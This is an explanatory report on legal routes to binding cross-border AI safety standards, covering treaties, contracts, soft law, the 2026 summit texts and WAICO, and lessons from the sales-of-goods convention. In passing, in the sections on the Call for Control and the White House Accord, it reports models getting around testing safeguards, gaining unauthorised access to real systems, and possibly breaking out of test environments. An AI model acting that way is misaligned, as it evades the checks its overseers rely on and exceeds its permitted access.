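# Treaty and contract models for binding AI safety standards across borders

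## How a promise becomes binding: treaties, contracts and soft law

AI safety standards are requirements on how developers test, secure and supervise artificial intelligence models. Some appear in national statutes, some in companies' own policies, and many in declarations that governments sign at summits. A standard is binding when the law gives someone a duty to meet it. A national legislature can create that duty by passing a statute, but there is no world legislature, so a duty that crosses borders normally has to come from an agreement, either a treaty between states or a contract made by companies. Lawyers developed both forms over centuries for purposes such as trade, shipping and arms control, and the proposals for AI draw on that work.

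### Where national rules stop

Suppose a company trains a model in country A, runs it on rented servers in country B and sells access to customers in country C. A requires safety tests only before a release on its own market, so the requirement doesn't apply to the company, which sells nothing there. B regulates the power use of data centres but not what the models inside them can do. C requires sellers to prove that their products are safe, but the training records and engineers are in A and the model is on a server in B. C's inspectors cannot enter a building in either country without its government's consent. They can fine the company's local branch, if it has one, or keep the product off C's market. A criminal in C then uses the model to break into a hospital's computers in country D, whose government never had any say over the model.

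*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation. Harm from AI crosses borders, as in the case of D's hospital. The hardware comes from a global supply chain, so governments along that chain have to cooperate to check who is building what. States also compete, so if A fears that developers will move somewhere with laxer rules, it has a reason to keep its own tests light.

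A country or bloc with a large market can regulate foreign developers to a fair extent on its own. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a developer that wants European customers has to comply. But the Act gives the EU little control over a model that its maker never offers in Europe, and a developer could leave most countries' markets without much loss.

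### Five kinds of text

A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that binds them under international law. A contract is an agreement that a national legal system will enforce between the people or companies that made it. Soft law covers declarations, codes and pledges that set out expectations but create no legal duty. Uniform law is a single set of private-law rules, usually in a treaty, that replaces differing national rules for cross-border dealings. The best-known example is the UN's 1980 convention on the international sale of goods. A model law is a draft statute that an international body offers to legislatures, which may enact, alter or ignore it. The UN's trade law commission wrote one on commercial arbitration in 1985, and dozens of countries have adopted it.

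| Text | Who can be a party | What creates the duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States and international organisations | Each party's consent, often by ratification | Other parties, through protest and countermeasures, or before a court that both sides have accepted |
| Contract | Companies, individuals, governments | The agreement, under some national law | The parties, before a national court or an arbitrator |
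| Soft law | Anyone willing to sign | Nothing; no legal duty exists | Nobody in court; critics can point to the broken pledge |
| Uniform law | States join; companies use the rules | The state's consent, which brings the rules into its private law | The companies in dispute, before a national court or an arbitrator |
| Model law | Nobody | The national statute that adopts the text | Whoever the statute empowers, such as a regulator |

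The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which supplies the basic rules, defines a treaty as an agreement between states "in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title. The UN's *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties, which is the most important test in practice. So the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is a statement of aspirations, while the 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, although both are called declarations. The same two governments could also sign a contract governed by national law, for instance to buy a building.

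Intention can be hard to establish afterwards. Guidelines of the Organization of American States (OAS) list terms and features typical of treaties, political commitments and contracts, but the list is only indicative, and no "magic words" make a text one or another. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention, is still working on the boundary. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, by its special rapporteur (Forteau, 2025), discusses the form and purpose of a set of draft conclusions on the subject. The commission's drafting committee put forward five of them in June 2026 (Fife, 2026). Negotiators of AI agreements who want to create a duty should say so plainly in the text, and readers should not assume that the word "commitment" in a summit text creates one.

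Most international texts on AI so far are soft law. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, traced a first wave of hundreds of non-binding ethics principles and a second wave of declarations after 2022; the first binding instruments came only in 2024. Governments can agree on soft law quickly, and companies can sign it alongside them. It can also become binding later. The UN guide gives the example of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose provisions may have become customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A legislature can also copy a voluntary code into a statute, and a buyer can write it into a contract. Some of the researchers in the review by Scholefield and colleagues recommend soft law for the near term because they expect treaties on AI to take too long. Until a pledge becomes binding in one of these ways,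 a signatory can abandon it without breaking the law.

### From negotiation to entry into force

A treaty starts as a negotiation between representatives who carry "full powers", a document that authorises them to act for their state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need this document. The negotiators then adopt the text. Under the Vienna Convention, adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting. Authentication then fixes the wording, after which no state can change it alone.

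Signature comes next, and its effect depends on the treaty. Many routine agreements between two states bind as soon as both have signed. Larger treaties usually require ratification, the act by which a state that has signed consents to be bound. In that case, signing only obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose (its central aim), and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a cap on the size of training runs and then sponsored a run far above the cap before the treaty took effect would arguably breach that duty, even though the cap itself would not yet bind it.

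To ratify, a state normally deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often an international organisation. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty will require, but it is also where treaties get stuck. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) (roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep") lists a parliamentary vote, consultation among ministries, a legal review and new domestic rules as steps that may be needed in between. A state that missed the signing can often accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification. When ratifying or acceding, a state may attach a reservation if the treaty and the Vienna Convention allow it. A reservation is a unilateral statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for that state.

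A treaty enters into force on the terms it sets. If it sets none, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. The process is simple with two states. Britain and Germany signed a treaty of friendship in July 2025 that includes cooperation on AI. They exchanged ratifications in Berlin, and the treaty entered into force on 8 October 2026, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026).

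When a treaty is open to many states, its drafters usually set the number of ratifications needed for it to enter into force. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius. Five signatories, including at least three member states of the organisation, must consent to be bound. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, so if the last necessary ratification arrived on 10 January, the date would be 1 May. By October 2026 the status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state. Four more signatories, at least three of them member states, therefore had to ratify.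 The EU had consented to be bound but was not yet a party, because the convention was not in force.

Treaties often take years to enter into force. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. Drafters can shorten the wait by requiring few ratifications or by letting states apply the treaty provisionally before it enters into force. But a treaty on frontier AI that requires few ratifications could take effect without the states where the leading developers work.

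### What a treaty in force demands

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and a majority of states cannot impose it on the others. Once it is in force, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and a party cannot use its national law to excuse a failure to do so. If a state's parliament refuses to pass a law the treaty requires, the state is still in breach until it withdraws in a way the law of treaties allows.

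Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty does not bind them for acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force. An AI treaty that took effect in 2028 would not cover a model that its developer had trained and withdrawn in 2027. A model trained before 2028 but still on sale that year is a harder case, so careful drafters would say in the text whether the treaty covers it.

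A treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent. A duty binds a third state only if the parties intend to create it and that state accepts it expressly and in writing. For a right, the law presumes that the third state assents. A treaty rule can bind a third state without its consent only if the rule becomes customary law, as most of the Vienna Convention's rules have. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a note for trade officials, describes the convention as a codification of existing custom that arguably binds every state. This matters because the United States signed the convention but never ratified it. No comparable custom exists on training or releasing AI models, so for now a state that stays out of an AI treaty has no obligations under it. In the example above, if A stays out, an agreement among B, C and D does not restrict the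 training.

### How a treaty reaches a company

A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, is normally not a party to any treaty. Instead, a state usually accepts a duty towards other states, then passes a statute that puts a matching duty on companies within its jurisdiction. The Council of Europe's AI convention works like this. Nearly all its operative sentences begin "Each Party shall" and require the party to adopt or maintain measures. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies that do not act on behalf of public authorities, and declare how it intends to do so. The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change people's domestic rights and duties until Parliament legislates.

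In some legal systems, courts can apply a treaty directly to private parties. Dutch courts can do so if the provision is definite enough, and United States courts do so if they regard the treaty as "self-executing", meaning that it needs no further statute. The 1999 Montreal Convention on air travel, for example, sets out what an airline owes an injured passenger in terms that a judge can apply as they stand. A duty on governments to "adopt measures" gives a judge almost nothing to apply to a company. Whether an AI treaty could ever work without national statutes therefore depends on whom its drafters assign duties to and what those duties are.

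Under the legislative route, a state that ratifies the treaty without passing a law to implement it is in breach, while companies are not bound. Even if every state ratifies, results will differ between countries. In *International CoE Convention on AI what to expect after its signature* (2024), the law firm Covington expected the EU to rely on the AI Act and the United Kingdom on future legislation, while the United States had no federal AI law to implement the convention's principles.

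### People who signed nothing

A contract can bind a developer without any parliament having to approve it. A customer in C can insist on safety tests, a right to audit and compensation if the model fails, and can sue or go to arbitration if the developer does not comply. This may work better for the customer than a treaty would.

The contract does very little for the hospital in D. As a rule, only the parties can enforce a contract, although many legal systems let them choose to grant rights to an outsider. The parties can also drop the safety clause, or agree a lower price for an untested model, without telling the hospital. The hospital can still turn to tort law, the law on harm between people who have no agreement. It would have to find a court with power over the developer, learn which country's law applies, and prove that the developer was at fault and that the fault caused the damage,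 with most of the evidence abroad. Even if the hospital wins, the developer may not have the money to pay.

In many commercial subjects, it does little harm to let the parties exclude a rule by agreement. If a shipment of steel arrives late, the loss falls mostly on the buyer and the seller, who could have bargained over it. But the dangers that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed (cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over a system) fall largely on people outside the contract. A safety standard that two companies can exclude by agreement leaves those people unprotected when both companies would gain by excluding it. The usual legal answer is a mandatory rule, which contracting parties cannot exclude and only a state can make.

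Treaties can do more than contracts for people who are not party to them, if the drafters want that. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to give the people affected an effective way to complain to the authorities about human rights violations that result from AI systems, whether or not they ever dealt with the developer. The 1960 Paris Convention on nuclear liability went further by making operators of nuclear plants liable to victims without proof of fault and requiring them to hold insurance. In its original form, though, it generally did not cover damage suffered in countries that had not joined, so a hospital in D would have had a claim only if D's government had ratified it.

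## What states and companies had signed on AI by December 2026

Between July and November 2026, governments and AI companies signed four prominent texts on AI, and the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister each proposed another. Of the four, only the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization is a treaty. Earlier pledges had no legal force either. In late 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models.

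### Reading for duties

Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a duty. In political texts, "will" usually expresses an intention, "should" a recommendation, and "believe" or "recognise" an opinion. A court weighs these verbs, along with the rest of the text, as evidence of what the signatories meant. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the minutes of a 1990 meeting were a binding agreement between Bahrain and Qatar. Bahrain's foreign minister, who had signed them, said he had meant only to make a political statement. The judges relied on the text of the minutes, which listed commitments the two states had accepted, and did not inquire into his intentions.

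Deadlines, outside checks and consequences also affect whether a promise matters in practice. If a promise has no deadline, nobody can say when inaction became a breach. Without an outside check, a breach may be known only to those who committed it, and signatories have little reason to avoid a breach that has no consequences.

| Text (2026) | Who signed | Typical verbs | Deadline | Outside check | Consequence of breach |
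|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 political leaders | "call on", "explore" | None reported | Requested of companies, none of which signed | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | The US president and executives of six companies | "should" | None reported | An external auditor, who reports to the company's board | None in law |
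| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies | "commit to", "recognize" | None | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, 16 July | 29 states, later 38 | "promote", "ensure", in the statement of purpose | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### The Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the Call for Control. According to Hindustan Times, 22 leaders endorsed it, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, which remains open. The endorsers cited recent cases in which models had got around testing safeguards and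 gained unauthorised access to real systems.

They want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to look into a new body under the UN that could write standards, help check compliance and convene governments once AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

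Almost all of this is a request for others to act. The companies that would do the testing did not sign, and a government that calls on all governments to coordinate has not promised to do anything on its own. The leaders also did not define the capability thresholds that would require a meeting, so no government could tell when one was due. The presidents and prime ministers who signed had the authority to sign a treaty that day if they had negotiated one.

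### The White House Accord

Eight days later, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the term that Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

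1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
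3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

The external auditor is the most substantial part of the accord. But according to Business Standard, the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, so each company presumably hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. If an auditor finds that a model can break out of its test environment, the directors ought to have the fault repaired, but no regulator has the power under the accord to stop them from releasing the model anyway. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which could narrow the differences between audits.

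Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, which suggests that the accord is not itself law. It also does not look like an enforceable contract, because American courts generally require each side to give or promise something in exchange, and neither press account mentions anything that the government promised the companies. The US government can get enforceable promises from companies when it wants them, as its security agreements with foreign investors show.

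The only firm deadline that day came in a separate executive order. Trump gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence".

### The Paris Declaration

Reports differ on how many parties signed in Paris. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The official text, which the Dutch foreign ministry published the next day as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is better evidence and lists nine of each. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord, while Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only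 the accord.

The words "shall", "will" and "should" do not occur in the declaration. The usual verb is "commit", but the commitments are often vague. Developers "are committed to working on" a clear governance structure, for example, and could keep that commitment for years without finishing one. "Must" occurs once, in a clause about internal governance and continuous risk management, but the developers only "recognize the importance" of that clause.

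Some of the promises are more definite:

- Developers commit to disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
- Developers commit to build in ways of shutting down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use.
- Policy makers commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, who should not have to fear retaliation.
- The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

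An outsider could check most of these promises, at least roughly. The shutdown promise has a large gap, because once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. Several signatories release their models' weights. The declaration also covers the removal of safeguards from these models, but the developers only "acknowledge the risk".

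The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This is the most demanding language in the declaration, but it adds little in law. Developers already had to comply with any standard set by statute before the Paris meeting, and they have nothing to comply with in countries whose authorities have set no standard.

Policy makers also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. The hospital in country D faces this problem because a criminal used a foreign model to attack its computers. This recognition gives the hospital no claim, but it suggests that nine governments accept that the problem exists.

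The declaration is almost certainly not a treaty, unlike the minutes that Bahrain's minister signed. It has no provisions on ratification, entry into force or disputes, companies signed it alongside states, and the Dutch government lists it as a "diplomatic statement". Under international law, a public statement can also bind a state without being a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its own announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although it had signed nothing. But the court required an intention to be bound, and the French statements concerned one specific act that France alone could perform. The declaration's commitments to share information or reinforce technical cooperation are much too loose to meet that standard. Its promise about whistleblower channels comes closest, but has no date or detail.

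### Two proposals without a text

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot impose that deadline. Member states make treaties, and the General Assembly's resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

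The US and China, two of those five, disagree about global governance of AI. The Russian technology site CNews reports that at a Security Council meeting in September the US representative firmly opposed it, while China's called for limits and close cooperation on safety. But the two governments announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

The General Assembly is also divided. In November its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-authors. Russia's deputy representative said the draft was meant to give developing countries wider access to the technology and prevent a monopoly by a few companies and states. CNews reports that Western delegations resisted the parts on sharing technology. The draft excludes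 military uses, and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December. Even if it passes, it will only be a recommendation. The vote suggests that a year is enough for a declaration of general principles, but a treaty with inspections by November 2027 seems very unlikely to me as things stand.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is trying a smaller forum, the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November he said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China are both G20 members, and neither signed the Paris Declaration, so the compact could bring in the two countries that matter most. It could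 also produce a weaker text, since the G20 works by consensus.

An agreement called a "compact" may or may not be legally binding. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Even a binding compact would therefore impose no obligations on British developers until Parliament passed such a bill.

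### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO, a global AI co-operation body, in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, according to The Business Times. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. By November there were 38 signatories.

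The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. According to the summary accompanying the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk also lists joint research and education projects and help with national strategies.

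None of these functions limits frontier models. The official summaries contain no duty to test a model, no cap on training and no right of inspection. Members of an international organisation normally have to pay contributions, take part in its governing bodies and give it the legal standing it needs to operate. In July, Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA* reported that the budget, the decision-making bodies and the shares of contributions still had to be worked out. Cameroon's signature gave it a seat in discussions on standards, but no guaranteed funding or computing power.

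WAICO could improve safety by harmonising standards. If its members agreed on a common test for dangerous capabilities and wrote it into their national laws, developers would have to pass it in up to 38 markets. Each government would have to make a further decision to adopt the test, and Chinese officials have so far stressed practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries as priorities.

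It is harder to establish whether the agreement is in force. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision published by Beijing Daily. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the financial news outlet Yicai, said China was the first to ratify and that work on setting up the organisation was continuing. On 18 November the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and that its foreign ministry would notify China, the depositary. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, and governments often use it because the domestic procedure is simpler.

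Klerk gave 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but gave the same date for the Russian decree accepting it. A decree can take effect in Russia while the treaty is still waiting for other countries. The Chinese and Russian announcements don't state how many ratifications are required, and only China's and Russia's acceptances are on record. The date is plausible if the agreement needs only two ratifications, but if it needs ten, the date can only be that of the decree. As of early December, 38 states have signed the treaty and at least two have approved it, but its entry into force is unconfirmed.

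### Who owes a legal duty

If WAICO's agreement is in force, it binds China, Russia and any other state that has consented to it, but only to membership of an organisation. If it is not in force, those states and the other signatories must still refrain from defeating its object and purpose, which is easy when the purpose is cooperation. The Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification and had not yet entered into force. Neither treaty imposes duties on companies, and the Call, the accord and the Paris Declaration create no legal duties for anyone.

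The companies' promises could still have legal effects through other laws. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord but had no external auditor might face a claim for misleading its customers. If the hospital in D sued a developer for negligence, its lawyers would have to show what a careful developer does. Six companies have now signed a description of careful practice that includes monitoring, internal checks, an outside audit and a board committee, and a judge could take it into account. The judge would not have to follow it, though, and a developer that had never signed would argue that the standard was only voluntary.

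## Optional uniform rules: the model of the sale of goods convention

The companies that signed the White House Accord and the Paris Declaration took on no legal duties, but courts do enforce the contracts these companies sign with customers. Governments could try to reach developers through those contracts by agreeing a treaty with a set of safety rules, which would become part of any cross-border contract unless the parties agreed otherwise. Under this approach, called optional unification, states choose whether to adopt the rules and contracting parties can opt out of them.

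The best-documented example is the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, or CISG. Delegates from 62 states approved it unanimously in Vienna in April 1980, and it entered into force in 1988. It sets out how offer and acceptance form a contract, what a seller must deliver, when a buyer may reject the goods and how a court calculates damages. Its drafters had goods such as machines and grain in mind, but almost 39 years of practice are good evidence of what companies do with rules they can opt out of.

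### Which sales the convention covers

Under Article 1, the convention applies when the buyer and the seller have their places of business in different member states, even if neither chose it or knows it exists. Suppose a company in Stuttgart sells a press to a factory in Ohio under a contract that covers only the price and the delivery date, and the press arrives with a cracked frame. Germany and the United States are both members, so a court in either country will apply the convention to decide whether the factory can send the press back. Schroeter's *The 1980 Vienna Sales Convention (CISG) as Standard Setter* (2024) traces how the drafters of many later commercial treaties copied this test.

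A second route covers businesses outside the member states. Each country's rules of private international law determine which country's law its courts apply to a cross-border dispute. If those rules lead to the law of a member state, the convention applies as part of that law. According to the Pace Institute of International Commercial Law, the United Kingdom has never joined, but if an English seller and a French buyer choose French law, a French court will apply the convention. Delegates disagreed about this route and accepted it only as a last-minute compromise. States can opt out of it by declaration, as the United States and Singapore have done.

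The convention does not cover most sales to consumers, or a seller's liability when the goods kill or injure someone. It governs only how contracts are formed and the rights and duties of the buyer and the seller, so a factory visitor injured by the cracked press would have to rely on national law.

### Leaving and joining by contract

Under Article 6, the parties can exclude the whole convention (the CISG) or change almost any of its rules. A clause saying that the CISG does not apply and that the law of Ohio governs the contract is enough, but lawyers often write less clear clauses. Several American courts have held that a clause choosing "the laws of New York" keeps the convention in place, because ratified treaties are federal law, which applies in New York. Kolb (2023) cites a federal appeals court that wanted an exclusion clause both to state that the convention does not apply and to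 name the law that does. Transnational Litigation Blog's *CISG Opt-Outs and Party Intent* sets out arguments on both sides of whether a general choice-of-law clause excludes the convention, a question that comes up repeatedly in the United States.

Most courts elsewhere are also reluctant to find an exclusion. *Empirical Evidence of Courts' and Counsels' Approach to the CISG* (Schroeter, 2014) describes a case that reached Germany's Federal Supreme Court in 2010. The lawyers on both sides had agreed on German law and argued from the German civil and commercial codes, and two lower courts had decided the dispute under those codes. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the convention is part of German law and the appeal court had not investigated whether the parties really meant to exclude it. A year earlier, Austria's Supreme Court had to decide whether a comma in a seller's standard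 terms meant that the parties had excluded the convention or chosen it. It found that they had excluded it, but conceded that strict grammar allowed the opposite reading.

Parties that fall outside Article 1 can still choose the convention, either by picking the law of a member state or by naming the convention itself. Arbitrators usually respect such a choice, and so do courts in mainland China. Courts in some other countries may treat the convention's rules as ordinary contract terms, which apply only as far as national law allows.

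### Ninety-seven members and many exclusion clauses

Measured by membership, the convention is a great success. It started with 11 parties and had 76 by September 2010, according to the *CISG Explanatory Note* (2010) from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The official register, the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods*, lists 97 parties, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The three newest are Turkmenistan, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda. As of 1 September 2026, India, Indonesia and South Africa had still not joined (UNCITRAL, 2026).

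The convention has a much weaker record on the other measure, how often companies use it. Researchers have surveyed lawyers since the 1990s, and most of these surveys asked whether the lawyers usually exclude the convention from the contracts they draft. The table combines the surveys that Schroeter collected with a newer German one by Meyer, in *Die praktische Bedeutung des UN-Kaufrechts in Deutschland*.

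| Lawyers surveyed | Responses | Share who usually exclude the CISG |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2004 | 479 | 42.2% |
| Germany, repeat survey published in 2021 | 554 | 52.9% |
| Austria | 319 | 55.2% |
| Switzerland, general survey | 396 | 40.8% |
| Switzerland, commercial and conflict-of-laws specialists | 170 | 62.1% |
| United States, 2004–05 | 48 | 70.8% |
| United States, 2006–07 | 236 | 55% |
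| China, about 2005 | 27 | 44.4% |
| Worldwide, 2009 | 347 | 13% always, 32% sometimes |

The small samples deserve little weight. Schroeter counts 50 responses in the first American survey and Spagnolo (2009) counts 48. The second count fits the percentage better, since 34 out of 48 is 70.8%. Most respondents specialized in international trade, so lawyers in general probably know the convention less well. Still, the larger surveys consistently show that about half of the lawyers who draft these contracts routinely exclude the convention, and in Germany the share has grown.

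*The Role of the CISG in U.S. Contract Practice* (Coyle, 2016) draws on more than 5,000 contracts and interviews with some of the people who drafted them. American companies excluded the convention even where it could never have applied, such as in contracts between two American firms. Almost none chose it, and some that had chosen it in the past now had a policy of excluding it. The companies preferred the law of their own country, followed by the national law of a neutral third country.

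Coyle found one clear exception in Chinese solar companies, which routinely chose the convention, partly because China's own sales law resembles it. Schroeter also points to contracts between Chinese and European businesses that name the convention as a compromise.

A company without a specialist lawyer is unlikely to exclude the convention from its contracts, so in the United States the convention may mostly govern the deals of companies that have never heard of it. Coyle considers this potentially unfair, since these companies have to litigate under rules that better-advised firms avoid.

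These findings suggest that American companies would hardly ever have used the convention if it had applied only to parties that asked for it. Some governments still prefer such opt-in rules. When the United Arab Emirates approved accession to the UN convention on enforcing mediated settlements in June 2026, it limited that treaty to settlements whose parties have expressly agreed to it, according to the National Law Review's *The UAE Accedes to the Singapore Convention on Mediation* (2026).

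### Vague rules and the votes they won

Many lawyers exclude the sale of goods convention from their contracts, although it took over a decade to draft. In *The Political Economy of International Sales Law*, Gillette and Scott (2005) blame the way the drafters worked. No contract covers every eventuality, so the law fills the gaps with default rules. They argue that a default rule saves money if it gives most parties the term they would have chosen themselves. Otherwise, the public pays to create a rule that few people want, and the parties pay again to exclude it.

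Gillette and Scott then look at the drafters' incentives. Two earlier sales treaties, adopted in 1964, had attracted no more than nine states each, partly because other countries saw them as too European. UNCITRAL wanted a text that capitalist, socialist and developing countries would all ratify. Its working group held nine sessions from 1970 to 1977 and rarely voted, so members needed wording that nobody would oppose. Gillette and Scott predict that drafters in this position will write many vague standards and tolerate different readings of them.

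The rule on defective goods illustrates the problem. A buyer loses the right to complain unless it notifies the seller "within a reasonable time" after it discovers the defect or ought to have discovered it. Delegates could accept this wording whether they were used to a deadline of a few days or several months. The convention sets an outer limit of two years after the buyer receives the goods, unless the contract's guarantee period provides otherwise. But within those two years, a seller cannot tell from the text when the buyer's time has run out, and courts in different countries may give different answers. Gillette and Scott would rather have countries compete to offer the contract law that traders want.

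Defenders of the convention accept that some of its wording is loose, but many of them think this was necessary to reach agreement and that courts can make the rules clearer over time. Schroeter counted more than 2,900 published decisions by courts and arbitrators and argued that complaints about uncertainty no longer had much substance. On this view, the main obstacle to using the convention is the effort of learning its 101 articles and the cases on them. Businesses seem less hostile to it than their lawyers. The model sales contracts of the International Chamber of Commerce and the German chambers of commerce both keep the convention, though the standard forms of particular trades often exclude it, usually in favour of English law.

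The American scholar John Honnold gave the US Senate another argument for joining the convention. He said exporters should compare it with the foreign sales law that might otherwise apply, such as that of Mongolia or China, rather than with American law, which foreign customers will not always accept.

The surveys partly support both sides. Uncertainty was a reason for excluding the convention for 58.1% of Austrian lawyers, 48.1% of Swiss lawyers and 43.2% of German ones, which supports Gillette and Scott. In a later survey only 6.1% of German lawyers complained of too little case law, against 33.3% of American ones, so the complaint may fade as decisions accumulate. But exclusion rose by more than ten percentage points in Germany, the country with the most published decisions, where it should have fallen if unfamiliarity were the main cause. Meyer reports that many German lawyers see the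 advantages of a neutral law but still find it easier to recommend their own. Lawyers would probably do the same even if an optional rule were well drafted.

The drafting problem would be at least as bad for AI. A text that the United States, China and the European Union could all accept might well require something as vague as "appropriate testing", and a developer's lawyer would have the same reasons to exclude it as a machine maker's lawyer has to exclude the CISG.

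### The Common European Sales Law

In October 2011 the European Commission proposed a different kind of optional regime, the Common European Sales Law. It would have covered cross-border sales of goods, digital content such as software, and related services. Loizou explains in *International Sales Law in Europe* (2021) that each EU country would have had its ordinary sales rules and a second, common European set, which would have applied only if the parties agreed to use it. Loizou compares this agreement to a railway switch that moves a contract onto another track within the same legal system.

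Suppose a Swedish online shop sold a camera to a customer in Italy. The shop would have offered the common rules, given the customer a standard notice explaining them and asked for consent. If the customer agreed, Italian law could still have governed the sale, but a judge would have applied the common European rules within it.

The European Parliament endorsed the proposal, with amendments, in February 2014. Later that year a new Commission took office, and the justice ministers of Austria, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote to ask for the proposal's withdrawal. In December the Commission announced that it would replace the proposal with a modified one. Loizou describes the withdrawal as an easy way to avoid an outright rejection.

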